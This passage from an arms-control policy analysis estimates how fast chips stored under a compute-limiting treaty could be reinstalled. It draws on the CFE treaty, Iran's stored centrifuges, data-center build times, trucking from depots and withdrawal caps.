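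A limit on chips would invite the same move before signature. Negotiations would probably take a year or more, and everyone would know roughly what to expect. An owner could ship chips to a country outside the agreement or assign them to a military agency that the text did not mention. The Senate committee thought the only practical remedy in 1990 would have been to negotiate faster. An alternative is to base the reductions on what each side held when the talks began, but a party that had already moved its stock would resist, and someone would need a reliable count from that date. For chips, production and customs records might supply one.

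The analogy with chips fails because distance does not make chips less useful. A tank in Siberia is thousands of kilometers from any war in Germany, so even an evasive transfer gave NATO some warning time. A cluster in Siberia can train a model as well as one in Frankfurt, so moving chips out of an agreement's area would give the other side no such warning time if a data center was ready to receive them.

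The storage regime ended with the treaty. Russia announced in July 2007 that it would suspend its participation, according to a note in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Russia found the inspections too intrusive and obstructed them when it could, until its withdrawal ended them.

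### Iran's centrifuges in the next hall

The Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was concluded in July 2015 between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It limited Iran's production of enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers pipe 100 to 200 of them together into a cascade. Because they work in groups, centrifuges resemble chips more closely than missiles or tanks do.

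Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed when it made the 2015 nuclear deal. It could keep 6,104 of its oldest type, the IR-1, with 5,060 at its main plant at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow, where the deal banned uranium enrichment for 15 years. The rest, about 13,000, went into storage, including roughly 1,000 of a newer type, the IR-2m, which enriches several times faster. Iranian crews removed them all in under three months, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had done what the deal required.

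Iran stored the removed centrifuges in Hall B of the Natanz plant, next to Hall A in the same underground complex, where the 5,060 permitted centrifuges kept running. The negotiators relied on monitoring rather than distance, using cameras, seals and daily access for inspectors on request. Iran also had to remove and store the pipework, valves and power equipment of the dismantled cascades, so that a centrifuge brought back into Hall A would have nothing to connect to.

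Iran could take a centrifuge out of Hall B only to replace a failed or damaged one of the same type. It could build new IR-1s only after the stored stock fell to 500, about a tenth of the number running at Natanz, and then only enough to keep the stock at that level. The IAEA's quarterly reports listed how many centrifuges Iran had withdrawn. The arrangement worked as long as Iran observed the deal, and it is the closest precedent for a replacement allowance for chips. Centrifuges and chips are both used in large numbers of near-identical units that fail at a fairly steady rate, so inspectors can compare withdrawals with expected failures.

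Breakout time for Iran has a narrower meaning than breakout in general. It is the time the country would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated this at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under the deal. Critics objected that Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that breakout would take about seven months if Iran reinstalled its IR-2m centrifuges.

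A simple calculation shows where a figure like that comes from. Suppose the machines in service would need *T* months, the stored ones would add capacity equal to *a* times what is already running, and crews reinstall them at a steady pace over *d* months. The time to finish is then

*t* = (*T* + *ad*/2) / (1 + *a*),

as long as the reinstallation ends first. The thousand IR-2ms would have roughly doubled the capacity at Natanz, so *a* is about 1. With *T* at 12 months and *d* at 3, the answer is 6.75 months. If reinstallation took twice as long, it would be 7.5. Had Iran destroyed the machines and been unable to build new ones in time, it would have stayed at 12. Slowing the reinstallation by three months gains about three weeks, while destroying the machines gains about five months.

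### Putting them back

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then dropped them in steps. The IAEA's reports allow a fairly close reconstruction of what it did with the stored type of advanced machine:

- In September 2019 Iran began reinstalling advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant at Natanz, including a cascade of 164 IR-2ms.
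- In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges.
- On 14 November 2020 it started up a first cascade of 174 IR-2ms in the main underground plant.
- In December 2020 its parliament passed a law that demanded at least 1,000 IR-2ms in use within three months.
- In early March 2021 three cascades, or 522 machines, were running, and a fourth was in place.
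- By 21 April 2021 Iran had installed six cascades, up to 1,044 machines, along with two cascades of another advanced type.

Between mid-November and late April, Iran added about 870 IR-2ms in 158 days, or between five and six a day. In 2015, it had removed machines at more than 100 a day. The comparison is rough, because Iran was also using the pace as a bargaining tool and sabotage hit the plant in April. But the engineers missed the law's deadline by a wide margin, which suggests they were not holding back much by then.

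Crews needed five months to rebuild the pipework, install the centrifuges and bring each cascade into operation, even though the machines were already inside the plant. If the machines had been stored 100 km away, transport would have added a few days.

Monitoring gave a good deal of warning, but warning is useful only to governments that can still act on it. Inspectors reported the reinstallation at each stage, and other governments knew about the first large cascade within days. They did not stop it, because Washington had already reimposed the sanctions that were its main threat and the European parties could not offset them.

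On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures, and the IAEA lost access to the recordings from its cameras, including those covering the stored centrifuges. A party that decides to empty its store can also cut off the monitoring that gives warning, as Iran did partway through.

Storing the old centrifuges also had no effect on new production. Iran later built and installed hundreds of more advanced centrifuges that had never been in Hall B. It seems to have left most of the old IR-1s in storage, since by 2022 the main plant had only six more IR-1 cascades than the deal allowed, or about 1,000 machines out of some 12,000 in storage. Owners of older chips might also leave them in storage if newer ones were available.

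Iran's breakout time fell to a few months by early 2021, according to the US government, and to about two weeks by 2023. Most of the drop came from its growing stock of enriched uranium. Reinstalled centrifuges contributed to that stock, and returning them to storage in Hall B would not have removed it. Similarly, a party that trains a powerful AI model during a breakout still has the model after the chips return to the depot.

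### Storage or destruction

In both cases the stored equipment remained usable, and the owner decided what happened to it. Destruction would have been a firmer limit. The Iran deal used it for the Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for weapons. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete. Undoing that required making a new vessel, whereas a stored centrifuge only had to be carried back and connected.

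Still, equipment that a state has promised to destroy remains in storage until the work is done. Russia's 6,000 tanks sat in the open for up to twelve years while Moscow said it lacked the money to destroy them. Cutting up a tank takes hours, but a shredder can destroy a chip in seconds, and inspectors could watch the destruction of a year's worth of withdrawn chips in a few weeks.

The effect of destroying equipment depends on how fast the owner can replace it. Iran could make its own centrifuges, so destroying the thousand IR-2ms would have set the country back only as long as it took to make a thousand more. Few countries can make advanced AI chips. For a country that depends on imports and faces export controls, the loss might be close to permanent, while a country with privileged access to the leading factories could buy new chips within a year or so. An equal duty to destroy chips would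 therefore do more harm to the side with the weaker supply, which would have good reason to insist on storage.

Parties would also have reason to prefer storage to destruction because it leaves each able to recover if the other abandons the agreement. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran still had its stored centrifuges and could use them to put pressure on the remaining parties. Storage made the deal easier to reverse, but Iran had refused throughout the negotiations to destroy its centrifuges and might never have signed a deal that required it to.

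## How long does it take to turn stored chips into a working cluster?

Iran needed about five months to bring some 870 stored centrifuges back into use, although they had never left the plant at Natanz. No one is known to have done the same with a large stock of AI chips, so the best evidence comes from companies that have built new clusters since 2024. Their experience suggests an owner with a ready data hall could have 50,000 stored chips running again in two weeks to three months. An owner without one would probably need at least four months, and often several years, mostly to build the hall and get electricity to it.

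### The order of work

Contractors need 18 to 24 months to build the shell of a new data center in most US markets, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*. A company can save much of that time by converting an existing building or using prefabricated modules. Giga Energy's *How Giga Builds AI-Ready Data Centers*, a sales page for such modules, gives a construction time of as little as eight weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months by traditional methods.

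The site also needs electricity. Before a utility can supply a large data center, it has to study the request, upgrade its lines and often build a substation. Electrical Contractor gives the average US wait as four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The company can apply for power while contractors are still building, but the utility often finishes last. Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power.

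The cluster also needs cooling, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Crews install chillers, pumps and pipes alongside the electrical equipment. They can test both systems before any chips arrive by using load banks, large heaters that draw as much power as the chips would. Giga Energy schedules these tests for the weeks when crews are still installing the last equipment.

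Racks usually arrive from the factory assembled. Crews roll each one into place and connect it to power, coolant and the network, which consists of switches and a very large number of optical cables. Crews can lay many of the cables before the racks arrive. Elon Musk's company SpaceX expands one of its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, by 110,000 chips at a time. In September 2026 Musk said it uses that increment because it is the number of fiber cables that fit into a central switch, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Climbs Premarket As Musk Teases 3 Nvidia Chip Waves*.

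Technicians then do a burn-in, running the chips under heavy load, commonly for some days, so that weak parts fail before a customer depends on them. They also install the software that divides a job among the chips, and check that every chip can reach the others at full speed. Training can start on the first part of the cluster to pass these tests.

Much of this overlaps, so adding up the steps would overstate the total. A better approximation is

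*T* = max(*B*, *P*, *C*) + *I* + *V*,

where *B*, *P* and *C* are the times for the building, power and cooling, *I* is the time to install racks and network, and *V* is the time for burn-in and software. Crews can fill one hall while contractors finish the next, so a large site can beat even this formula. In a ready hall the first term is zero, and only *I* and *V* remain. Without a ready hall, the first term is usually so large that halving *I* would hardly change the total.

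### Company claims and satellite images

Companies announce their building times, but they choose which start and end dates to use. Epoch AI, a research group, makes independent estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table compares the announced and estimated times for the first phase of four large sites. Trainium2 is Amazon's own AI chip, and the GB200 is an NVIDIA product that came after the H100.

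| Site | First phase | Company account | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Tennessee | 100,000 H100s | 122 days | All running by early September 2024 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | About 500,000 Trainium2s | 7 months | 16 months |
| Abilene, Texas | About 100,000 GB200s in two buildings | Just over a year | 16 months for one building, 19 for both |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 110,000 GB200s | 91 days | Almost 8 months |

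The best-known claim is for Colossus, which Musk's AI company xAI built in 2024 in a former appliance factory. NVIDIA announced that it and xAI had finished the site in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026.

According to HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years*, the 19 days cover only the time from setting up the hardware to first using it for training. Some people have mistaken this for the time xAI took to install 100,000 chips. Colossus first went into service in July 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 25,000 H100-equivalents running on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September, so the first job probably used a small part of the cluster.

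xAI also started without enough grid power. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* (2025) reports that the company ran the site on gas turbines until a substation connected it to the grid some ten months later. A builder that had waited for the substation would have taken more than a year.

The 91-day figure for Colossus 2 comes from SpaceX's stock-market filing. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* compares it with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, crews began clearing land next to an existing building at the end of February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running around 19 October. Ninety-one days before that is 20 July, almost five months after the clearing began. Both accounts could be right if SpaceX counted only the later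 part of the work.

3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk later announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, although by Epoch AI's estimate it had cooling for only about 350 megawatts at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the chips and their supporting equipment could draw 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 megawatts by mid-June.

Amazon's account of New Carlisle also begins after work on the site had started. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that crews were clearing land from February 2024 and that the seven buildings were operating in June 2025. The June date is less certain because Epoch AI inferred it from how long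 the roofs had been finished, so Amazon may be right that the buildings opened in the spring.

The developer Crusoe announced in September 2025 that two buildings at Abilene were live, just over a year after construction began, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. But Epoch AI concludes in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, from a satellite image taken that month, that only one building was finished. The other still had trucks and construction equipment around it, and Epoch AI dates its opening to late December.

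Epoch AI's forecasts have also been too early. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that New Carlisle would pass one gigawatt of total power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later estimates imply that New Carlisle reached that level by late March and Colossus 2 between April and June. Abilene had only six of its eight buildings in service on 10 September. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI postponed its Abilene dates in April, after Oracle disclosed that only 200 megawatts was operating.

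### How fast crews can fill a hall

None of these builds began with a ready hall, so the totals in the table would greatly overstate the time needed to reinstall stored chips. The periods when crews were mainly adding chips are a better guide, and Epoch AI's dates allow a rough estimate of their length for three of the builds.

| Site and period | Chips added | Days | Chips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
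| Colossus, August to September 2024 | 75,000 | 22 | 3,400 |
| Abilene, first building, June to September 2025 | 50,000 | About 90 | 560 |
| Colossus 2, April to June 2026 | 220,000 | 70 | 3,100 |

At these rates, 50,000 chips would take 15 days, 90 days and 16 days respectively. The rates are very uncertain, because the satellite images are often weeks or months apart and a crew may have installed racks long before a company switched them on. Abilene was probably slow because its hall was unfinished, a delay that a ready hall would avoid. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, but contractors were not due to finish the interior until September.

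A building that looks finished may not be ready for use. Abilene's third and fourth buildings seemed complete from above on 24 March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they entered service only in late May, based partly on their absence from Oracle's April statement. For new buildings, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to allow for interior work, racks and networking. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones its estimated start date until there is evidence that the equipment has arrived.

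A party that put withdrawn chips back into their old hall would have some advantages over all these builders. The power, the cooling and perhaps the cables would already fit the chips, and the software settings would still exist. The chips would have survived their first months of use, when manufacturing faults tend to show, so technicians might shorten the burn-in. But moving a rack can loosen connections, and seals and pumps in a liquid cooling system can deteriorate when idle. If the agreement had also required the owner to remove the switches and cables, as the Iran deal did with pipework, crews would have to rebuild the network too.

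A party could also start computing before the last rack is installed. Musk's batches of 110,000 show that a very large cluster can grow in sections, each useful once its part of the network is complete. If crews install 50,000 chips at a steady pace over 30 days and switch them on as they go, the party loses only about 15 days of the full stock's computing. Trucking the chips from a depot would add a day or so to any of these figures.

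### Racks that arrive assembled

NVIDIA has tried to shorten the remaining work. Each of its 72-chip racks has 18 sliding trays of four chips. In the GB300 racks that companies installed in 2025 and 2026, workers had to run cables and coolant hoses inside each tray. The next generation, Vera Rubin, replaces the cables with a circuit board down the middle of the tray, which NVIDIA says speeds up assembly and servicing.

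The published assembly times all seem to come from NVIDIA, and they don't quite agree. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives about 100 minutes for a GB300 tray and an 18-fold reduction for the Vera Rubin tray, which would take between five and six minutes. An NVIDIA executive told Fast Company Middle East that the new tray takes five minutes instead of two to three hours and has a 95 percent chance of working the first time. Hashrate Index, a company blog, lists two hours for a whole rack, down from two days. A reporter for Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* watched NVIDIA put a tray together in minutes, but that was a demonstration in the company's own laboratory.

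Nearly all of this saving occurs in the factory. A rack that leaves the factory complete needs the same connections in the hall whether its trays took minutes or hours to build, so the new design would barely change the installation rates above. It would speed up repairs, because technicians can swap a tray in about five minutes.

The new design matters more if an agreement requires owners to take racks apart before storing them. A strict version of the Soviet promise about tanks beyond the Urals would have owners store the trays in pieces, with the chips' circuit boards in one depot and the cables, hoses and frames in another. If 100,000 GB300 chips came back in this form, workers would have 25,000 trays to rebuild. At 100 minutes of one person's work per tray, the job would take about 41,700 hours of labor, or 26 days for 200 people on eight-hour shifts. If each tray took one eighteenth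 of the time, the same 200 people would finish in a day and a half. Unlike 26 days, that is too short to be a real obstacle, so a rule that relied on disassembly would lose most of its value as owners replaced their GB300s with Vera Rubin.

Owners could not take the hardware apart much further and store the bare chips, because manufacturers solder the chips to boards and desoldering thousands of them would damage many.

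### Chips with nowhere to go

The situation is very different when a party has chips but no ready hall. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his problem was not a shortage of chips but a lack of "warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings that already have power and cooling. He also spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", as Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) reports.

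Nadella's remark is good evidence that at least one very large operator held stored chips for lack of power, because this was awkward for a chief executive to admit. But he gave no number, and other companies may not have been in the same position. Abilene is a smaller example with more precise dates. Some of the racks that began to arrive there in June 2025 must have been on site before their hall was ready, although it is hard to know for how long.

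The stock of waiting chips depends on how late the halls are. If an operator receives *r* chips a month and its halls open *d* months late, it will hold roughly

*S* = *r* × *d*.

If 50,000 chips arrive each month and the data center is three months late, 150,000 chips accumulate in storage. Delays of that length are common. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the satellite analysis firm SynMax finds possible delays at two sites in five and expects major projects to miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies deny it. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the energy research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects planned for 2026 to run late because of power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. The real stock is probably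 smaller than this calculation suggests, because operators can delay their orders and demand is strong enough that the chips could easily go to other buyers.

Power remained a serious problem in 2026. Abilene's developers had hoped to expand to as many as 20 buildings, but people involved in the project told The Information that the Texas grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were built, which would take several years. In May 2026, civil rights and environmental groups asked a court to shut down the gas turbines that supply Colossus 2. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in satellite images.

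For an owner in this position, when the chips start running depends on the utility and the contractors, wherever the chips are stored. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that it takes more than four years in some cases to go from buying land to finishing a data center. The sites that Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt.

Even a very fast builder would give the other side some warning. According to Epoch AI, large data centers are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is big enough to see from above. At Colossus 2, satellites photographed 121 chillers and several unfinished turbine connections on 8 September 2025, about six weeks before the first cluster was running.

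Fast builders can set up data halls in places inspectors may not expect. In October 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would put 220,000 chips into a former police shooting range and about 200,000 into a former food warehouse, starting them up in late November and December. Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* notes that these dates are Musk's targets and that SpaceX had published nothing to confirm them. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* cites analysts who think the company starts building well before it has decided how to power a site. It then brings in turbines on trucks. The Colossus 2 campus had 89 of them, with a total capacity of about 2.5 gigawatts. A party with a stock of mobile turbines and chillers could turn an ordinary warehouse into a data hall in months, whereas waiting for a grid connection would have taken years.

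### Why a limit would create ready halls

The current shortage of empty halls with power is not a reliable guide to how many would be available under an agreement. Such halls are scarce today because delay is expensive, so companies fill each one as soon as it has power. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt data center in the United States a year late would cost more than $500 million over the life of the site, over 5 percent of its total value.

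A limit on installed computing would reverse this on the day it took effect, because every hall emptied of chips would be ready to receive them again. The first building at Abilene held chips equivalent to about 127,000 H100s. Removing them would leave 103 megawatts available for computing equipment, and the operator could reinstall the chips within weeks.

Waiting chips would reach the same position on the day their hall gained power. A party planning a breakout would prefer to act just after a large new hall gained power, so inspectors would need to know the state of the halls as well as the number of chips in storage. Removing the chillers and transformers from an emptied hall would move it back into the slower category. Replacements can be hard to get. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers.

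### Must the chips return to one site?

A party that could spread a training run over several data centers could install 10,000 chips in each of five that had spare power. It would not need a single hall ready to hold all 50,000.

Engineers have generally preferred to keep a training cluster in one place. Oracle places the chips of its largest clusters, including the one at Abilene, within a two-kilometer radius to keep the delay between them short. Amazon's Project Rainier, by contrast, is spread over three states, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti describes the model Claude as running on the project's million chips, but this doesn't establish that one training job uses all of them at once.

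Whether the distance between chips matters depends on what they have to exchange. Engineers commonly train many copies of a model at once, giving each a different batch of data. The chips that share one copy exchange intermediate results many times in each training step. The copies exchange results only once per step, to average the corrections each has calculated for the model's parameters.

Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a site 1,000 km away and return. If the chips sharing a copy of the model had to wait for 1,000 such exchanges in every step, the delay would be 10 seconds per step, about as long as the step itself might take. For copies that exchange data with each other once per step, the delay would be only 10 milliseconds. The chips sharing a copy therefore have to be at one site, but different copies can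 be far apart.

Training one copy of a model does not take many racks. It needs very roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. One Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, according to Hashrate Index, though a copy would need more than one rack because intermediate results also take up memory.

The capacity of the link between sites is the harder constraint. A trillion corrections at 16 bits each come to 16 terabits, which must be sent in each direction. The table is for two sites, with steps that take 10 seconds of computing and chips that wait while the data travels. These numbers are illustrative.

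| Capacity of the link | How often the sites exchange | Time per exchange | Running time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terabits a second | Every step | 0.8 seconds | 7% |
| 1 terabit a second | Every step | 16 seconds | 62% |
| 1 terabit a second | Every 20 steps | 16 seconds | 7% |

A party with good fiber between its data centers would lose little. With poor fiber, it could let each site work alone for many steps before exchanging updates, but the model would learn less from each step. The table does not include this effect, which tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges.

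Practical results fit this picture, though the best-documented ones are small. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, with the sites exchanging data infrequently. It reported that the chips were computing 83 percent of the time, and 96 percent when all of them were in the United States. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated fiber network would let its new data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta work on the same training jobs. That project is closer to the scale that matters for a breakout, but companies rarely publish how much speed they lose on such runs.

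A party could therefore send withdrawn chips to any ready hall that is well connected to the others, including one much closer to the depot than the chips' original hall. This is another reason for a depot rule to measure distance from every place that can run chips.

Some uses of a breakout would need almost no connection between sites. Inference, or running many copies of a finished model, requires much less communication than training. Musk described the network in the former food warehouse, which will be used for inference, as much simpler than the one for training, with half as much fiber. Crews could probably install stored chips faster for inference than for training, and a party that already had a powerful model could start using each rack soon after it arrived.

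## How much delay would a distant depot add?

Suppose an owner has 100,000 stored chips and a ready hall with room for all of them. If the chips are in a depot 1,000 km away, the owner loses less than a day before crews can start installing them, or about three days if the crews wait for the last truck. Installing them would take about a month, even at the fastest rate estimated from satellite images in the previous section. Distance therefore adds little delay. It may add warning time, because the owner has to move the chips on public roads instead of down a corridor.

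### 139 truckloads

For simplicity, each chip in this example counts as one H100-equivalent and each rack holds 72 chips. The stock then fills 1,389 racks, or 139 truckloads at ten racks per truck.

Ten crated racks are close to the most a truck can carry. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* gives the crated weight of a 72-chip GB300 rack as nearly 4,000 pounds, or 1.8 tonnes, so ten weigh about 18 tonnes. US highway limits leave a standard truck about 20 tonnes for cargo. The owner could fit more racks on each truck by leaving off the crates, at a greater risk of damage on the way. TechRadar gives 3,000 pounds for a bare rack of the previous generation, the GB200. At that weight a truck could carry 14 racks, and the owner would need only 100 loads.

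The whole move takes roughly

*T* = (*n*/*k*) × *h* + *d*/*v* + *h*,

where *n* is the number of loads, *k* the number of loading docks in use, *h* the hours needed to load or unload one truck, *d* the distance and *v* the average speed. The first term is the time to load all the trucks, and the other two are the last truck's drive and unloading. The table assumes five docks working day and night, two hours to load or unload a truck, and an average speed of 70 km an hour, with two drivers taking turns on the longer route.

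| Step | Depot 100 km away | Depot 1,000 km away | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, last truck | 1.4 hours | 14.3 hours | Assumed speed |
| Loading all trucks and unloading the last | 58 hours | 58 hours | Assumed docks and handling time |
| Whole move | 2.5 days | 3 days | Sum of the rows above |
| Installing 100,000 chips | 29 days | 29 days | 3,400 chips a day, from Epoch AI's dates for Colossus |

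Driving is the smallest part of the delay, even when the depot is 1,000 km away. Doubling the number of docks would save the owner 28 hours, about twice as much as moving the depot 900 km closer.

The delay would be even shorter than three days, because crews wouldn't have to wait for the last truck. They could start once the first truck was unloaded, about 5 hours after the order if the truck came from the nearer depot and 18 hours after if it came from the farther one. They wouldn't then have to wait for more racks, because even a single dock could send out 8,600 chips a day, more than they could install. Five docks could send out about 43,000 a day, nearly 13 times as many as crews installed daily at Colossus.

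### The run that the chips would do

How much a delay matters depends on what the owner wants the chips for. During training, chips usually work well below their maximum speed. At 40 percent of it, an assumed figure, the stock performs

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 operations a day.

The chips would take about seven hours to pass the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimates, would take 146 days.

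These times are upper bounds, because 72-chip racks hold newer, faster chips than the H100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*, a GB300 rack performs 0.36 exaflops in training at 8-bit precision, or 5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. Scher and colleagues would count operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the chips actually use, whichever is higher, so a party could not hide part of a run by using lower precision.

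| Chips | Operations a day | Time to 10^24 | Time to 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit, 40% of maximum speed | 3.4 × 10^24 | 7 hours | 146 days |
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit, 50% of maximum speed | 8.5 × 10^24 | 2.8 hours | 59 days |
| 100,000 GB300 chips, 8-bit, 40% of maximum speed | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.4 hours | 29 days |

The middle row uses the assumptions that Scher and colleagues make for their own run times.

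If all the chips started three days late, the 146-day run would take 149 days, an increase of 2 percent. Few governments would notice the difference in a race for a powerful model. For GB300 chips, the same three days would add about 10 percent to a 29-day run.

The three-day delay matters much more under a ban on runs above 10^24 operations, where it would lengthen the time to reach the limit from 7 hours to 79. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Inspectors who took the full 12 hours would be too late if the run needed only 7 hours to reach the limit, but a three-day delay would give them more than two days on site before the run passed it.

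However, both comparisons assume that every chip would otherwise start at once. If crews install *r* chips a day and switch them on as they go, and each chip performs *q* operations a day, the total after *t* days is

½ × *r* × *q* × *t*².

At 3,400 chips a day, the party would pass 10^24 operations after about four days, with some 14,000 chips running. The larger run would take about 161 days, because on average only half the chips would be running during the first 29 days. A depot 1,000 km away would raise these times to about 5 and 162 days. Burn-in would add the same amount to each of them.

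The delay is smaller still for a party that has other chips in service. The formula for Iran's centrifuges applies, except that *ad*/2 becomes *ad* because the stored chips all start together, *d* days late:

*t* = (*T* + *ad*) / (1 + *a*).

With 100,000 chips in service and another 100,000 in the depot, *T*, the time the chips in service would need alone, is 146 days, and *a* is 1. The run takes 74.5 days with a three-day delay and 73 days without it. The delay adds only a day and a half because the chips in service keep working while the trucks are on the road.

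### Days that someone can use

A small delay could still be worth having if it gave the other side time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. One of them is six months behind. If it secretly resumes work, the leader has to detect this and restart its own program before the other catches up, so

detection time + restart time < catch-up time,

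unless the pause is due to end earlier anyway. In Gan's example, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost when the time left to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19.

A three-day delay would lengthen the catch-up time by a tenth of a month. By interpolation between Gan's figures, that would keep the agreement worthwhile for less than two weeks longer. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep it worthwhile for almost 13 months longer. The payoffs in the example are assumptions, and the model doesn't include depots, but the gap is so large that halving the cost of monitoring would probably still help more under other reasonable inputs.

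The argument for a depot is that it could make a breakout visible sooner. Chips stored in the next room can be moved without going outdoors, so the first outside sign may be heat from a hall that is already working. With a depot, the first sign could be a truck leaving it, before crews have installed any racks. This could add days or weeks of warning, much longer than the delay the depot adds.

A longer route would add little delay, but it would make the move harder to explain as routine traffic because it requires more trucks. Five docks together send out 2.5 trucks an hour. About four loaded trucks would be on the road at once on a 100 km route, compared with about 36 on a 1,000 km route. If each truck returned for another load, the owner would need roughly 80 trucks for the longer route instead of 17.

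The chance of detection depends on how closely someone is watching. If observers have a probability *p* of noticing the move on any one day, they notice it within *n* days with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of detection each day, their chance over three days is about 88 percent. If the daily chance is 1 percent, because nobody watches the depot and the satellites are pointed elsewhere, their chance over three days is about 3 percent.

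Detecting a violation would be only the first step in responding to it. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, which distinguished collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. All three have to fit into the warning time. In Iran's case, other governments had the information early but no countermeasure that worked.

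Scher and colleagues' draft might be slow at this point too. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve any challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a site that another party finds suspicious. The council makes active decisions by consensus. If that rule covers challenge inspections, either country could delay an inspection of its own sites for longer than the trucks would need. The draft would reduce this problem by giving inspectors regular access to declared sites and leaving each country free to gather its own intelligence. Even so, a few days' warning would be useful only if the parties had already agreed on a response.

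Short warning times also pressure governments to act before they are sure. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes a proposal to put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which would leave each country's computing exposed to the other. Friedman argues that this could encourage sabotage or pre-emptive attack, or lead to rapid destruction during a false alarm. A depot would raise a milder version of this problem, since it could hold about $3 billion worth of chips in one place, at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s. If a fire destroyed a data center and its operator sent 40 trucks of replacements from the depot, a government that believed it had three days to stop a breakout might not wait for an explanation.

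### A cap on withdrawals

An agreement could add more delay by limiting how many chips can leave the depot. If a party could withdraw 2,000 chips a week, it would need 50 weeks to withdraw all 100,000.

The party could start computing long before the last chip left. If it started using each batch of chips on arrival, it would pass 10^24 operations after 11 days and complete the 5 × 10^26 run after about 45 weeks. The cap would more than double the length of the large run, but it would do much less to enforce the lower limit. Eleven days is shorter than the 14 days' notice that Scher and colleagues would require before a transfer.

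All of this assumes a party that obeys the cap, but a party that had decided to break the agreement would have no reason to. It would send out all 139 loads in three days. Distance would still slow it down, because the trucks would have to make the drive.

The cap would still be useful as a tripwire. Each truck carries 720 chips, so the third truck to leave in a week would bring the total to 2,160 and put the party in breach, with 136 loads still in the depot. Without a cap, the party could give notice of a very large transfer, describe it as maintenance or a move to another depot, and remain within the rules until the chips were running in a hall. The other side would have to guess at its intentions for most of that time.

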